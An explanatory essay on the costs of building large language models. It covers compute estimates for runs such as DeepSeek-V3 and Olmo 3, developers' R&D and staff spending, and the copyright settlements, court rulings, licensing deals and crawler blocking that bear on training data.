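The best-known cost figure for a training run is the $5.576 million that the Chinese company DeepSeek gave in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The model performed about as well as leading commercial models of the time. The run used 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips, made for the Chinese market.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
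|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

DeepSeek calculated the total by multiplying its GPU-hours by an assumed rental price, so it isn't a record of what the company spent. According to the report, the total covers only the official training of DeepSeek-V3 and excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data, which at frontier developers can cost more than the final run. It also leaves out staff, data preparation and the purchase of the cluster. The $5.576 million is roughly what someone who already had the finished training method, the text and the software would pay to rent chips for one successful run.

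The run also went unusually smoothly. DeepSeek never had to restart from an earlier copy of the model to recover from a training problem, so the total includes little repeated work of that kind.

Ettinger and colleagues cite DeepSeek's figure as an example of how developers usually report costs, but chose elapsed time as a more representative measure. The difference is clearest in post-training, where DeepSeek lists 5,000 GPU-hours and the nine days for Olmo 3 come to 221,000. Some of that gap reflects extra computation, since Olmo 3 went through long training in step-by-step reasoning. But the Olmo 3 figure also includes failed and repeated runs, evaluations and idle chips, which DeepSeek's apparently leaves out.

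DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours are plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general formulas to DeepSeek-V3's design and estimates 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, a tenth fewer than DeepSeek reported. Its cost estimate of $2.9 million is about half of DeepSeek's, mostly because it assumes a much lower price per GPU-hour.

### Using part of the model for each token

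DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts, so it uses only some of its 671 billion parameters for each token. If it used all of them, the run would take 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the formula would put the cost at about $84 million, 15 times what DeepSeek paid.

In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token passes through every parameter. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into separate blocks, called experts. A small component called a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. In DeepSeek-V3, the router picks eight experts in each such layer, and each token uses about 37 billion parameters in all. For these models, the first step of the estimate becomes

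FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens.

This gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, which would take about 2.3 million GPU-hours and cost about $4.6 million. Pretraining actually took 2.66 million GPU-hours, which corresponds to 35 per cent utilisation.

The saving requires extra engineering because the chips still have to hold all 671 billion parameters in memory. The experts are therefore spread across many servers, and tokens have to travel between them. According to DeepSeek's report, chips would have spent about as much time communicating as computing if they had done the two in turn. DeepSeek wrote software that does both at once and limited each token to experts on at most four servers.

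If the router keeps sending tokens to the same few experts, the others learn little and their chips sit idle. After each training step, DeepSeek's software therefore slightly lowers the score of any expert that received too many tokens and raises the score of any that received too few.

The Chinchilla ratio is also harder to apply to a mixture-of-experts model. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 22 tokens per total parameter, which is close to the ratio, but on 400 per active parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues studied only dense models, so their result doesn't determine which count to use.

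### Calculating with shorter numbers

Lower precision reduces the cost by changing the second step of the estimate. DeepSeek did most of its heavy arithmetic in FP8, which uses eight bits for each number where bfloat16 uses 16. Chips can in theory multiply these shorter numbers twice as fast. The number of FLOP stays the same, but the peak speed doubles, so at equal utilisation the GPU-hours and the cost would halve.

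Eight bits can represent very few values. To fit a set of numbers into FP8, a program has to scale them all so that the largest one fits, and a single unusually large number can shrink the rest until they round to almost zero. DeepSeek instead scaled the numbers in small groups, with 128 values per group for intermediate results, so that an outlier affects only its own group.

H800 chips keep only about 14 bits of accuracy when they add up the products of FP8 multiplications, which led to errors of nearly 2 per cent in one of DeepSeek's tests. The program therefore moves the running totals to a more accurate part of the chip after every 128 additions. DeepSeek also kept the most sensitive steps, such as routing and attention, in 16 or 32 bits. In trials on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25 per cent of the loss with bfloat16.

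The final run fell short of the full doubling. DeepSeek's chips each averaged about 340 trillion useful operations a second in pretraining, by the simple count, compared with 300 trillion for Olmo 3, which used bfloat16 throughout. Some of the arithmetic still used longer formats, and the traffic between experts probably reduced the gain further.

Together, the two methods greatly reduce the cost of using a large corpus. DeepSeek needed 180,000 GPU-hours for each trillion tokens, so a team could train a model of the same design on one pass over FineWeb in 2.7 million GPU-hours. That would cost $5.4 million at $2 an hour, or about $8 million at the November 2026 rental price of an H100. The dense 500-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would cost $63 million at $2 an hour. The team would first need software as efficient as DeepSeek's, and neither figure for the DeepSeek design includes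 the cost of developing it.

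## Experiments, staff and the whole bill at the frontier

DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure leaves out all the runs that led to its recipe. Developers try ideas on small models, scale up the promising ones, generate synthetic text, and train some models they never release. A developer's R&D compute includes all this work and the final runs, but not inference, the computing that answers users' requests.

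Few developers publish what they spend on R&D compute, but two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to when they sold shares on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those figures with the estimated cost of the final runs behind the companies' released models. It was published with Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing and money behind AI, and includes the institute's earlier estimate for OpenAI.

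| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

OpenAI spent about nine dollars on other R&D compute for every dollar it spent on final training runs. Z.ai spent about seven and MiniMax between three and four. MiniMax's lower ratio would fit a company that skips some experiments by learning from the leaders, but Z.ai also trails the leaders and its ratio is close to OpenAI's.

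### How reliable the shares are

Denain and Wu took the two Chinese companies' total R&D compute from their share prospectuses, but had to estimate the cost of the final runs. They assumed that developers spend the money about three months before a model's release, so they matched each period's spending to the models released one quarter later. They then converted each model's FLOP into GPU-hours and dollars, much as in the estimates for the Pile and FineWeb.

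The conversion leaves a lot of room for error. For ordinary training, Denain and Wu assumed a price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour and 15 to 35 per cent utilisation, partly to allow for the slower memory and links of H800 chips. A run of 10^24 FLOP would cost $1.2 million at 35 per cent utilisation and $1.50 per GPU-hour, and $5.6 million at 15 per cent and $3. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random. In each repetition they applied the same price and utilisation to every model, so mistakes about one model do not cancel out mistakes about another.

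Reinforcement learning is harder to price. In this stage, a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens the behaviour behind the successful ones. Generating the attempts leaves much of each chip's capacity idle. Denain and Wu's main text gives a utilisation of 5 to 20 per cent, but their appendix gives 1 to 10 per cent. Using the middle of the appendix's range would make the estimated cost about three times as high.

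MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that its final run cost about $18 million, with a plausible range of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 per cent, with a range of 6.4 to 23.5 per cent. That is a lower bound, because they removed Hailuo's final runs but not the experiments behind them.

The totals are also uncertain. Denain and Wu count $141 million of R&D compute for MiniMax over twelve months, while a separate Epoch AI breakdown gives $142 million for only the last nine of those months. If the nine-month period is right, the yearly total was higher and final runs made up a smaller share of it. Z.ai's total includes the computing it rented but not the hardware it owned, which also makes its share for final runs look too high.

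OpenAI's total comes from documents the company showed investors in September 2024, so it includes a forecast for the last months of the year. OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on training compute. It also listed $1 billion of research compute, after spreading the cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread and doubled the $1 billion, which gives a total of $5 billion. With a three-year spread, the total would be $6 billion, and final runs would account for 8 per cent of it.

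OpenAI probably spent most of its $480 million on GPT-4.5, a very large model released in February 2025. Epoch AI estimated, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, that the model's final training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At $2.10 per chip-hour, running 65,000 chips for 120 days would cost about $390 million.

Despite these doubts, final runs are very likely the smaller part of the bill. They would reach half of R&D compute only if the estimates were too low by a factor of about two for MiniMax, four for Z.ai and five for OpenAI.

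These shares measure spending, and a dollar buys less computation in an experiment than in a final run, because experiments crash and chips sit idle while someone examines the results. Final runs therefore account for a larger share of a developer's FLOP than of its spending.

### Trial runs for choosing the text

Deciding how to filter a corpus can cost more than filtering it. Reading samples rarely shows whether a filter will improve a model, so builders have to train small models on differently filtered data and compare them.

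The 80,000 GPU-hours used for FineWeb would cost $160,000 at $2 an hour, 14 times what Ettinger and colleagues paid to run their rule-based filters over 104 crawls. The 70-odd trial models took about 1,100 GPU-hours each on average, and most had about 1.7 billion parameters. By the formula, training a model of that size takes about 200 GPU-hours on 28 billion tokens, the length of the shorter trials, and about 2,500 on 350 billion tokens, the length of the longer ones.

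Li and colleagues ran 416 baseline experiments for *DataComp-LM*, varying the training text and the size of the run. Each experiment took 26 to 7,300 GPU-hours, so the total could be anywhere from 11,000 to 3 million GPU-hours. Researchers can do most of the screening with small models, because a dataset that did well with a small model usually did well with a larger one.

In the comparisons that led to DCLM-Baseline, the cost rose quickly with the size of the test model. FastText beat the other filters in a comparison of seven 1.4-billion-parameter models, which took about 240 GPU-hours each to train, or about $3,400 in all at $2 per GPU-hour. The later tests used 7-billion-parameter models, which take at least 3,700 GPU-hours each. Four of those runs, enough to compare three filtering strengths and two sets of example documents, would cost about $30,000.

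Ettinger and colleagues used one-billion-parameter models to decide how much of each kind of text to put in Olmo 3's training mix. They divided the web text by topic and trained many of these small models, each on a different random blend. They then fitted formulas that predict benchmark scores from the blend, and searched for the blend with the best predicted scores. When new sources arrived during the project, they avoided repeating the whole search by keeping the proportions they had already chosen and treating the existing blend as a single source.

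Each such test is cheap, but the method needs many. Training a one-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens takes about 420 GPU-hours, or $850. A hundred such runs would cost $85,000. That is about 3 per cent of the bill for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, but more than seven times the cost of its rule-based filtering.

These tests cover only the choice of text. Developers also have to test the model's design, training settings and post-training methods. Some problems appear only in large models, so frontier developers run larger trials, often called derisking runs, before they commit to a final run.

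### Three ways to price a model

The cost of a model also depends on how one accounts for the chips and staff. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) priced leading models in three ways.

Their first method charges each run for the value that the chips lose while they work on it. A developer that buys chips still owns them after the run, but they are worth less because newer chips do more work per dollar. Cottier and colleagues assumed that a chip loses about 28 per cent of its value in a year. Their approximation is

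amortised cost ≈ value of a chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. Suppose a chip costs $40,000, including its share of the server and the network. The charge is then about $1.47 for each hour of use when the chip is new, and $1.07 when it is a year old. Electricity comes on top. On average, the AI chips made up 44 per cent of the cost by this method, the rest of the servers 29 per cent, networking 17 per cent and energy 9 per cent.

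The second method multiplies chip-hours by a cloud rental price, as in the estimates for Olmo 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It needs less information, but Cottier and colleagues found that it gives totals about twice as high on average as the first method. They consider the lower figures more realistic for frontier developers, which mostly own their chips or negotiate private prices.

The first method also depends on chips losing value steadily, which they have not done recently. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose by more than a third between October 2025 and March 2026, so owners lost less to depreciation than the formula implies. However, owners who could have rented out their chips gave up more income by using them.

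The third method covers a model's whole development. Cottier and colleagues multiplied the compute of the final run by 1.2 to 4 to allow for experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning, then added the pay of the researchers, engineers and managers. They applied this method to only four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra, and OPT-175B, Meta's copy of GPT-3.

For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, the choice of what to count changes the answer twentyfold.

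| What the figure counts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Hardware and energy for the final run, amortised | $40 million |
| Hardware for all of the model's development, amortised | $90 million |
| Purchase price of the hardware used for training | $800 million |

A developer that cannot rent hardware needs the purchase price at the start. The amortised figures are a better guide to what the model itself cost, because the same hardware can go on to train or run other models.

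### What staff add

In the third method, staff made up 29 to 49 per cent of the total cost, computing hardware 47 to 64 per cent and energy 2 to 6 per cent. If hardware's share for GPT-4 was also between 47 and 64 per cent, developing the model cost between $140 million and $190 million in total.

The staff share is a rough estimate. Cottier and colleagues counted the contributors listed in each model's paper, which grew from 25 for GPT-3 to 284 for GPT-4. They usually assumed that a contributor spent about 20 per cent of a full-time job on the model, with a range of 5 to 80 per cent. They put annual pay at $210,000 to $690,000, including company equity. Without equity, staff accounted for a third of the total cost or less.

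The highest staff share, 49 per cent for Gemini Ultra, is probably unusual. Google trained the model on its own chips, which cost it less than buying Nvidia's, so hardware was a smaller part of the bill. The Gemini paper also listed 941 contributors, many of whom may have done very little.

Recent company accounts suggest that staff now make up a smaller share of costs. Epoch AI divided the operating expenses of three developers into R&D compute, inference and other costs. One of the three is Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models.

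| Millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
| Inference | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff | 2,900 (30%), with other costs | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
| Other costs | | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

Excluding inference, staff account for 17 per cent of costs at MiniMax and 24 per cent at Z.ai. Both figures include share-based pay, yet they are below Cottier and colleagues' range. At Anthropic, staff and other costs together account for 41 per cent, so the share for staff alone must be lower. The Anthropic column is less certain than the others because it relies on press reports of the company's own projections.

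One likely reason for the difference is that Cottier and colleagues allowed for too few experiments. Based on GPT-3, OPT-175B, BLOOM and data from Meta, they assumed that development takes up to four times the compute of the final run. Denain and Wu's shares imply four to ten times. R&D compute is a broader measure, since it also includes basic research and models a company never releases, but the company has to pay for those too.

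Even the third method leaves out two costs that may be large: the data centre buildings, and the acquisition of training data.

### How fast costs have grown

Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of the final training run for frontier models grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 2.9. Their sample was 41 models released up to the end of 2023, each of which ranked in the top ten for training compute when it came out. Estimates based on cloud rental prices grew almost as fast, by a factor of 2.5 a year, so the choice of method affects the growth rate much less than it affects the estimated cost of any one model. They calculated that if costs kept growing by a factor of 2.4 a year from GPT-4's $40 million, the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

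Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, gives a more recent and higher estimate of the growth in training costs, 3.5 times a year. It estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown five times a year since 2020. The two rates are consistent if a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute each year, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate that the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023.

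If costs grow 2.4-fold a year, they double every nine or ten months and rise 14-fold in three years. At 3.5-fold a year, they double every six or seven months and rise 43-fold in three years. Starting from GPT-4, the higher rate would put the cost of the largest run at nearly $5 billion by the start of 2027.

GPT-4.5, released almost two years after GPT-4, is a partial check on the two rates. If costs grew 2.4 times a year, its final run should have cost about $220 million amortised, or about $440 million at rental prices. If they grew 3.5 times a year, the rental figure would be about $920 million. Epoch AI's middle values for the number of chips and days give an estimate of about $390 million, which is closer to the lower rate, but its ranges are wide enough to allow either.

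### What the leading companies spend now

OpenAI's 2024 computing budget was $6.8 billion, of which $1.8 billion, or 26 per cent, was for inference. The inference figure probably leaves out the cost of running OpenAI's models inside Microsoft's products, which Microsoft paid. For 2026, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute, according to Epoch AI. That is more than seven times the 2024 budget and averages $5.7 million an hour, about twice the whole bill for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

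Anthropic's spending is easier to follow because the company filed to sell shares in October 2026. It spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). In the third quarter it spent nearly $10 billion. That is a rate of almost $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023, according to You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year, outpacing OpenAI’s 3x* (2026).

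Some of the latest increase reflects higher prices. Anthropic's third-quarter bill included $5 billion for computing under short-term commitments, which cost considerably more than the same computing under multi-year contracts, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). Compute and infrastructure rose from 48 per cent of revenue in the second quarter to 58 per cent in the third. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company blamed its $567 million operating loss mainly on this short-term computing. It had made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter.

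Most of Anthropic's computing still goes to developing models. Downing (*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026) estimates that less than a third of the first-half compute bill went on serving customers. That would be under $3 billion, and most or all of the remaining $6 billion or so would have gone to R&D. If final training runs took the same share of R&D compute as at the three companies in Denain and Wu's study, Anthropic spent between $0.6 billion and $1.4 billion on them in six months. The company may well divide its budget differently, so this range shows only the likely scale.

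Anthropic has also published a small part of its R&D breakdown. It estimated that in one week of July 2026, safety work used about 6 per cent of its R&D compute and AI-driven research about 12 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

Both companies expect to spend far more. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. At its third-quarter rate, the company would take more than 22 years to spend that much. Much of the money is for dedicated data centre capacity, which Anthropic expects to cost less than the short-term computing it now buys.

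## Paying for the right to use the text

Downloading a corpus doesn't give anyone the right to train on it. Copyright automatically covers most writing, including blog posts and product reviews, and the people who assemble corpora rarely own what they collect. Hugging Face publishes FineWeb under an open licence, but the licence covers only the collection. Writers keep the rights to their pages, and a developer who trains on FineWeb copies their work.

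In the United States, whether those copies need permission depends on fair use, a rule that allows some unlicensed copying. Judges weigh whether the use is transformative (serves a new purpose), the nature of the work, how much the copier took, and whether the copying harms the market for the original. Daily Journal's *Courts grapple with copyright limits as AI training lawsuits surge* reports that a lawyer for Meta thinks most of the remaining litigation will be about market harm.

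### Books3 and the Pile

Books3, the Pile's collection of pirated books, came from the developer Shawn Presser, who in 2020 released the text of about 197,000 books from Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site. Gao and colleagues included them in the Pile because books help a model learn to follow long passages.

In the summer of 2023 the Danish anti-piracy group Rights Alliance demanded that The Eye, the volunteer archive hosting the Pile, take down Books3. The Eye complied, and Hugging Face disabled its copy. The Eye's download of the full Pile later stopped working. Books3 and the four other subsets missing from monology's copy of the Pile made up nearly a quarter of the original text.

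By the time Books3 was taken down, several companies had already used its books to train AI models, and copies still circulate through file sharing. Anthropic downloaded Books3 in early 2021 and later downloaded books from much larger pirate libraries.

### The authors' settlement with Anthropic

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training Claude on their books was fair use, but that saving more than seven million pirated books in a "central library" was not, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). Alsup also allowed Anthropic to buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans. Anthropic faced a trial over damages for the piracy and agreed to pay $1.5 billion, the largest known copyright settlement in the United States. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín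 gave final approval on 20 July 2026.

Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* explains that the sum is so large because owners of registered works can claim damages set by law without proving any loss. These range from $750 per work to $150,000 for deliberate infringement. For the 482,460 books on the settlement's list, the total could have been between about $360 million and $72 billion. The settlement comes to $3,109 per book.

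Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that owners claimed 440,490 of the books and should receive about $3,127 for each, after $122 million in lawyers' fees and other costs. Where a publishing contract is still in force, the author and the publisher normally take half each. The publisher Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list and could receive about $21 million. Anthropic is paying in instalments until September 2027, and late appeals, two of them by law firms seeking a share of the fees, could delay payments to authors.

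The settlement cost more than 120,000 times as much per book as one training pass over a book with a 32-billion-parameter model. A 70,000-word book has about 93,000 tokens, so one pass takes 1.8 × 10^16 FLOP, which costs about 2.5 cents at $2 per GPU-hour and 40 per cent utilisation.

| Spending | Amount | $1.5 billion as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 | $2.75 million | 545 |
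| GPT-4's final run, amortised | $40 million | 38 |
| GPT-4.5's final run, at rental prices | about $390 million | 4 |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure, third quarter of 2026 | $9.9 billion | 0.15 |

Anthropic now spends $1.5 billion on compute and infrastructure about every two weeks. The same amount would have paid for training the largest Olmo 3 model 545 times.

The settlement does not show what a licence to train would cost. It resolves claims over past copying, not over Claude's output, and it sets no precedent. Under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic could have bought one printed copy of each book, probably for well under $50, scanned it and trained on the scan.

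### What other US courts have decided

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for an AI developer, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but he put much more weight on market harm. PYMNTS reports that Chhabria worried generative AI could "flood the market" and weaken the incentive to write, a complaint Alsup had compared to objecting to teaching schoolchildren to write well. Meta won because the 13 authors who sued had offered too little evidence of harm. Chhabria wrote that training on copyrighted books without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances, so an author with better evidence could win before him.

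Ross Intelligence, a start-up, lost in the first case on AI training to reach a US appeals court. It had built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, a research service that Thomson Reuters owns. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, many using Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in court opinions. In September 2026, three Third Circuit judges held in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that copying 2,243 headnotes was not fair use.

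*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains the judges' reasoning. Ross's users never saw the headnotes, but Ross used them for the same purpose as Westlaw, to help researchers find relevant law. Ross could also have written its own questions from about ten million free court opinions, and the judges wrote that "ease is not a justification for copying". Taking less than a tenth of 1 per cent of Westlaw's headnotes didn't help Ross.

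The decision does not settle the law for chatbots, because Ross's program generated no text and only returned passages from public judicial opinions. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect the court's reasoning to be tested in generative AI cases almost immediately. The closest parallel would be a chatbot trained on news articles that then competes with the newspapers.

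That is close to what publishers allege in the largest pending case, which combines suits against OpenAI and Microsoft by the New York Times, the Authors Guild and others. Both sides have asked Judge Sidney Stein to rule on fair use without a trial. In November 2026 Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). Film and music industry groups mostly support the publishers, while technology groups and library associations support OpenAI.

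Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, puts the number of works the news publishers are suing over at 10.8 million. At the minimum of $750 per work, damages would come to $8.1 billion, about two months of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026. The total could be much smaller, because the law counts a compilation as one work, and a court might treat a whole newspaper issue as a compilation.

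Music publishers are also suing Anthropic over song lyrics. At a hearing in late October, the judge called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. In early November, a judge dismissed claims covering more than 20,000 songs but let the publishers try again, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. In *AI Copyright Lawsuit Developments in 2025*, the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, counts more than 70 copyright suits against AI companies.

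### What licences cost

Some developers pay for text instead of relying on fair use, though few prices are public. Reddit and Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, disclosed their prices to investors. The Wall Street Journal reported prices for News Corp and the New York Times, and authors whom HarperCollins approached made its offer public.

| Owner of the text | Buyer | Date | Price |
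|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Google and others | early 2024 | $203 million in total, over two to three years |
| Informa | Microsoft | May 2024 | at least $10 million at first, then yearly payments |
| News Corp | OpenAI | May 2024 | more than $250 million over five years |
| HarperCollins | reportedly Microsoft | November 2024 | $5,000 per book for three years, half to the author |
| New York Times | Amazon | 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year |

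News Corp's licence works out at about $50 million a year, enough to train the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 about 18 times. Part of the money pays for the right to display or summarise current articles in a chatbot, which licences of this kind usually include.

HarperCollins's offer of $5,000 per book works out to about 5.4 cents per token for a book of 93,000 tokens. At that rate a trillion tokens would cost about $54 billion, so a developer could license a selection of good books this way but not a web-scale corpus.

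Licence sales also matter in the lawsuits. Copyright owners argue that free copying costs them licence fees, which would count as market harm. Alsup and Chhabria both rejected that argument. Chhabria found it circular, because the fees are lost only if the law required the developer to pay them. The more licences publishers sell, the easier it becomes to argue that a market exists, which is one reason both sides watch these deals.

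### Blocking crawlers and charging them

Site owners who don't want to sell their text can ask crawlers to stay away, usually by adding a line to robots.txt that names the crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot or Common Crawl's CCBot. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on C4, a corpus that Google made from Common Crawl. Between 2023 and 2024, robots.txt files came to forbid the use of at least 5 per cent of all C4's tokens and at least 28 per cent of those from its most important and actively maintained sources. Sites' terms of service restricted crawling for 45 per cent of all the tokens.

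The three shares differ so much because the web has many neglected pages whose owners never edit robots.txt, while news sites and forums do edit theirs. Terms of service are harder to act on because a program can't reliably read them. The figures are more than two years old, and blocking has probably spread since.

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested what a developer loses by respecting these blocks. Models trained without the blocked pages did about as well on general knowledge, but worse in specialised fields such as biomedicine when major publishers were among the blocked sites. Some crawlers ignore robots.txt, so developers who obey it give up text that others still collect.

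Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, and many site owners use it to block the crawler because AI companies train on the archive. A block keeps a site out of future crawls but does not by itself remove the copies in old ones. Corpora built from Common Crawl will therefore rely more on older text for the sites that block it. Historians and linguists who use the archive lose the new pages as well.

Site owners can charge AI crawlers instead of blocking them. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and started a trial of Pay Per Crawl. When a crawler requests a page, Cloudflare responds with a "payment required" code and a price. The crawler can request the page again with an offer to pay, and Cloudflare collects the money for the site owner.

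Even at one cent a page, the August 2026 crawl would cost about $21 million, roughly five times what Elbaz's foundation gave Common Crawl in its first 15 years. Common Crawl could not pay that much for a crawl it gives away, though a large company could pay it for a copy to keep.

### A corpus of openly licensed text

Using only text that anyone may reuse avoids most of these costs. EleutherAI did this for the Common Pile, which it released in June 2025 after two years of work with universities, companies and other non-profits. The dataset has 8 TB of text in the public domain or under licences that let anyone use, change and redistribute it for any purpose. At the Pile's 0.293 tokens per byte, that is about 2.3 trillion tokens, or a sixth of FineWeb.

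Most of the effort went into working out which text qualified. Software can identify licences for code, but it was not reliable enough for other text, so the team used information from trusted sources and checked by hand, partly to catch people who had put an open licence on someone else's work. Public domain status was even harder to establish, because it varies between countries and few works are clearly labelled. The corpus includes almost 300,000 public domain books, many with errors from old scanning software.

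To test the corpus, EleutherAI and its partners trained two models with seven billion parameters, one on one trillion tokens and one on two trillion. They report that both performed about as well as leading models of the same size and training length that used unlicensed text, such as Meta's first two generations of Llama. The larger run would cost about $118,000 by the usual formula.

EleutherAI also trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora. The Common Pile did better than three other openly licensed collections and about as well as the original Pile, but worse than FineWeb. EleutherAI attributes the gap to FineWeb's much larger starting pool, which allowed stricter filtering, and this fits the evidence from quality classifiers. A developer who uses only open text gets a somewhat worse model for the same training cost. The gap would probably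 matter more for a run of 15 trillion tokens, which would have to repeat the Common Pile more than six times.

EleutherAI also argues that the lawsuits have changed what companies publish more than what they train on. Researchers at some companies told the group that they could not release work on training data because of litigation. This secrecy is relevant to newer requirements to disclose training data.

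### What it would cost to pay every writer

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimate what it would cost to hire people to write a training corpus from scratch. They assume that a person types 30 words a minute without stopping to think, and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries:

cost per word = $3.85 ÷ (30 × 60) ≈ $0.0021

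At this rate, a 70,000-word novel costs $150 and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* costs $85,560. The fifteenth edition actually cost $32 million to produce, not counting printing. Kandpal and Raffel deliberately chose low figures to avoid being accused of exaggeration.

They applied the rate to 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. The text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training for every model, about 300 times as much for GPT-4 and about 6,000 times as much for DeepSeek-V3. The DeepSeek figure seems to count each token as a whole word. At three words for every four tokens, the 14.8 trillion tokens would cost about $24 billion, or roughly 4,300 times the $5.576 million training bill.

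Kandpal and Raffel then compared the cost of the text with the annual revenue of ten organisations that train large models. The cost exceeded a tenth of revenue for eight of them and exceeded total revenue for three. They conclude that only the wealthiest companies could pay even these rates.

One objection to requiring payment for training text is that a model learns from text as a person does, and a programmer who earns a promotion after reading a blog post owes the blogger nothing. US courts are now ruling on a version of this argument. Another objection is that if payment were required, only the richest companies could afford large-scale training.

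The method charges each model the full cost of its text, although training doesn't use text up and many developers could share one payment. It also values a page of spam the same as a page of a textbook. Paying for all of FineWeb would cost about $24 billion, but paying for only the 1.3 trillion tokens in FineWeb-Edu would cost about $2.1 billion. Most people who write online do so for their own reasons, so the cost of hiring them is a poor guide to what they would accept for text they have already written. The estimate is better evidence of how much labour went into a corpus than of what a fair price would be.

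Paying the writers would be difficult at any price, because few web pages reliably identify who wrote them. Kandpal and Raffel suggest royalties, a share of a model's revenue, as an alternative to paying in advance.

### Do rights costs favour rich companies?

Two claims about these costs seem to conflict. One is that paying for text would entrench the richest companies, because only they could afford it. The other is that free text subsidized those companies, because they had the computers to use the most of it and the customers to profit from it.

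The evidence that these costs entrench large companies is strongest where the cost is a fixed sum. Anthropic could afford a $1.5 billion settlement, but Ross shut down in 2021, citing the cost of being sued, five years before the appeal court ruled. A licence at News Corp's price would be a small part of OpenAI's budget but many times the entire cost of training Olmo 3. Companies that collected text before site owners began blocking crawlers also have an advantage that newcomers can't easily buy.

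The subsidy claim is also correct, though incomplete. If the text in a 15-trillion-token run is worth a tenth of Kandpal and Raffel's estimate, the developer has received $2.4 billion of writing for free. A company that sells access to the model turns some of that into revenue, while EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI gave their models away. But free text mattered more to the small groups relative to their budgets, because the volunteers who built the Pile, unlike OpenAI, could not have bought a substitute for Common Crawl.

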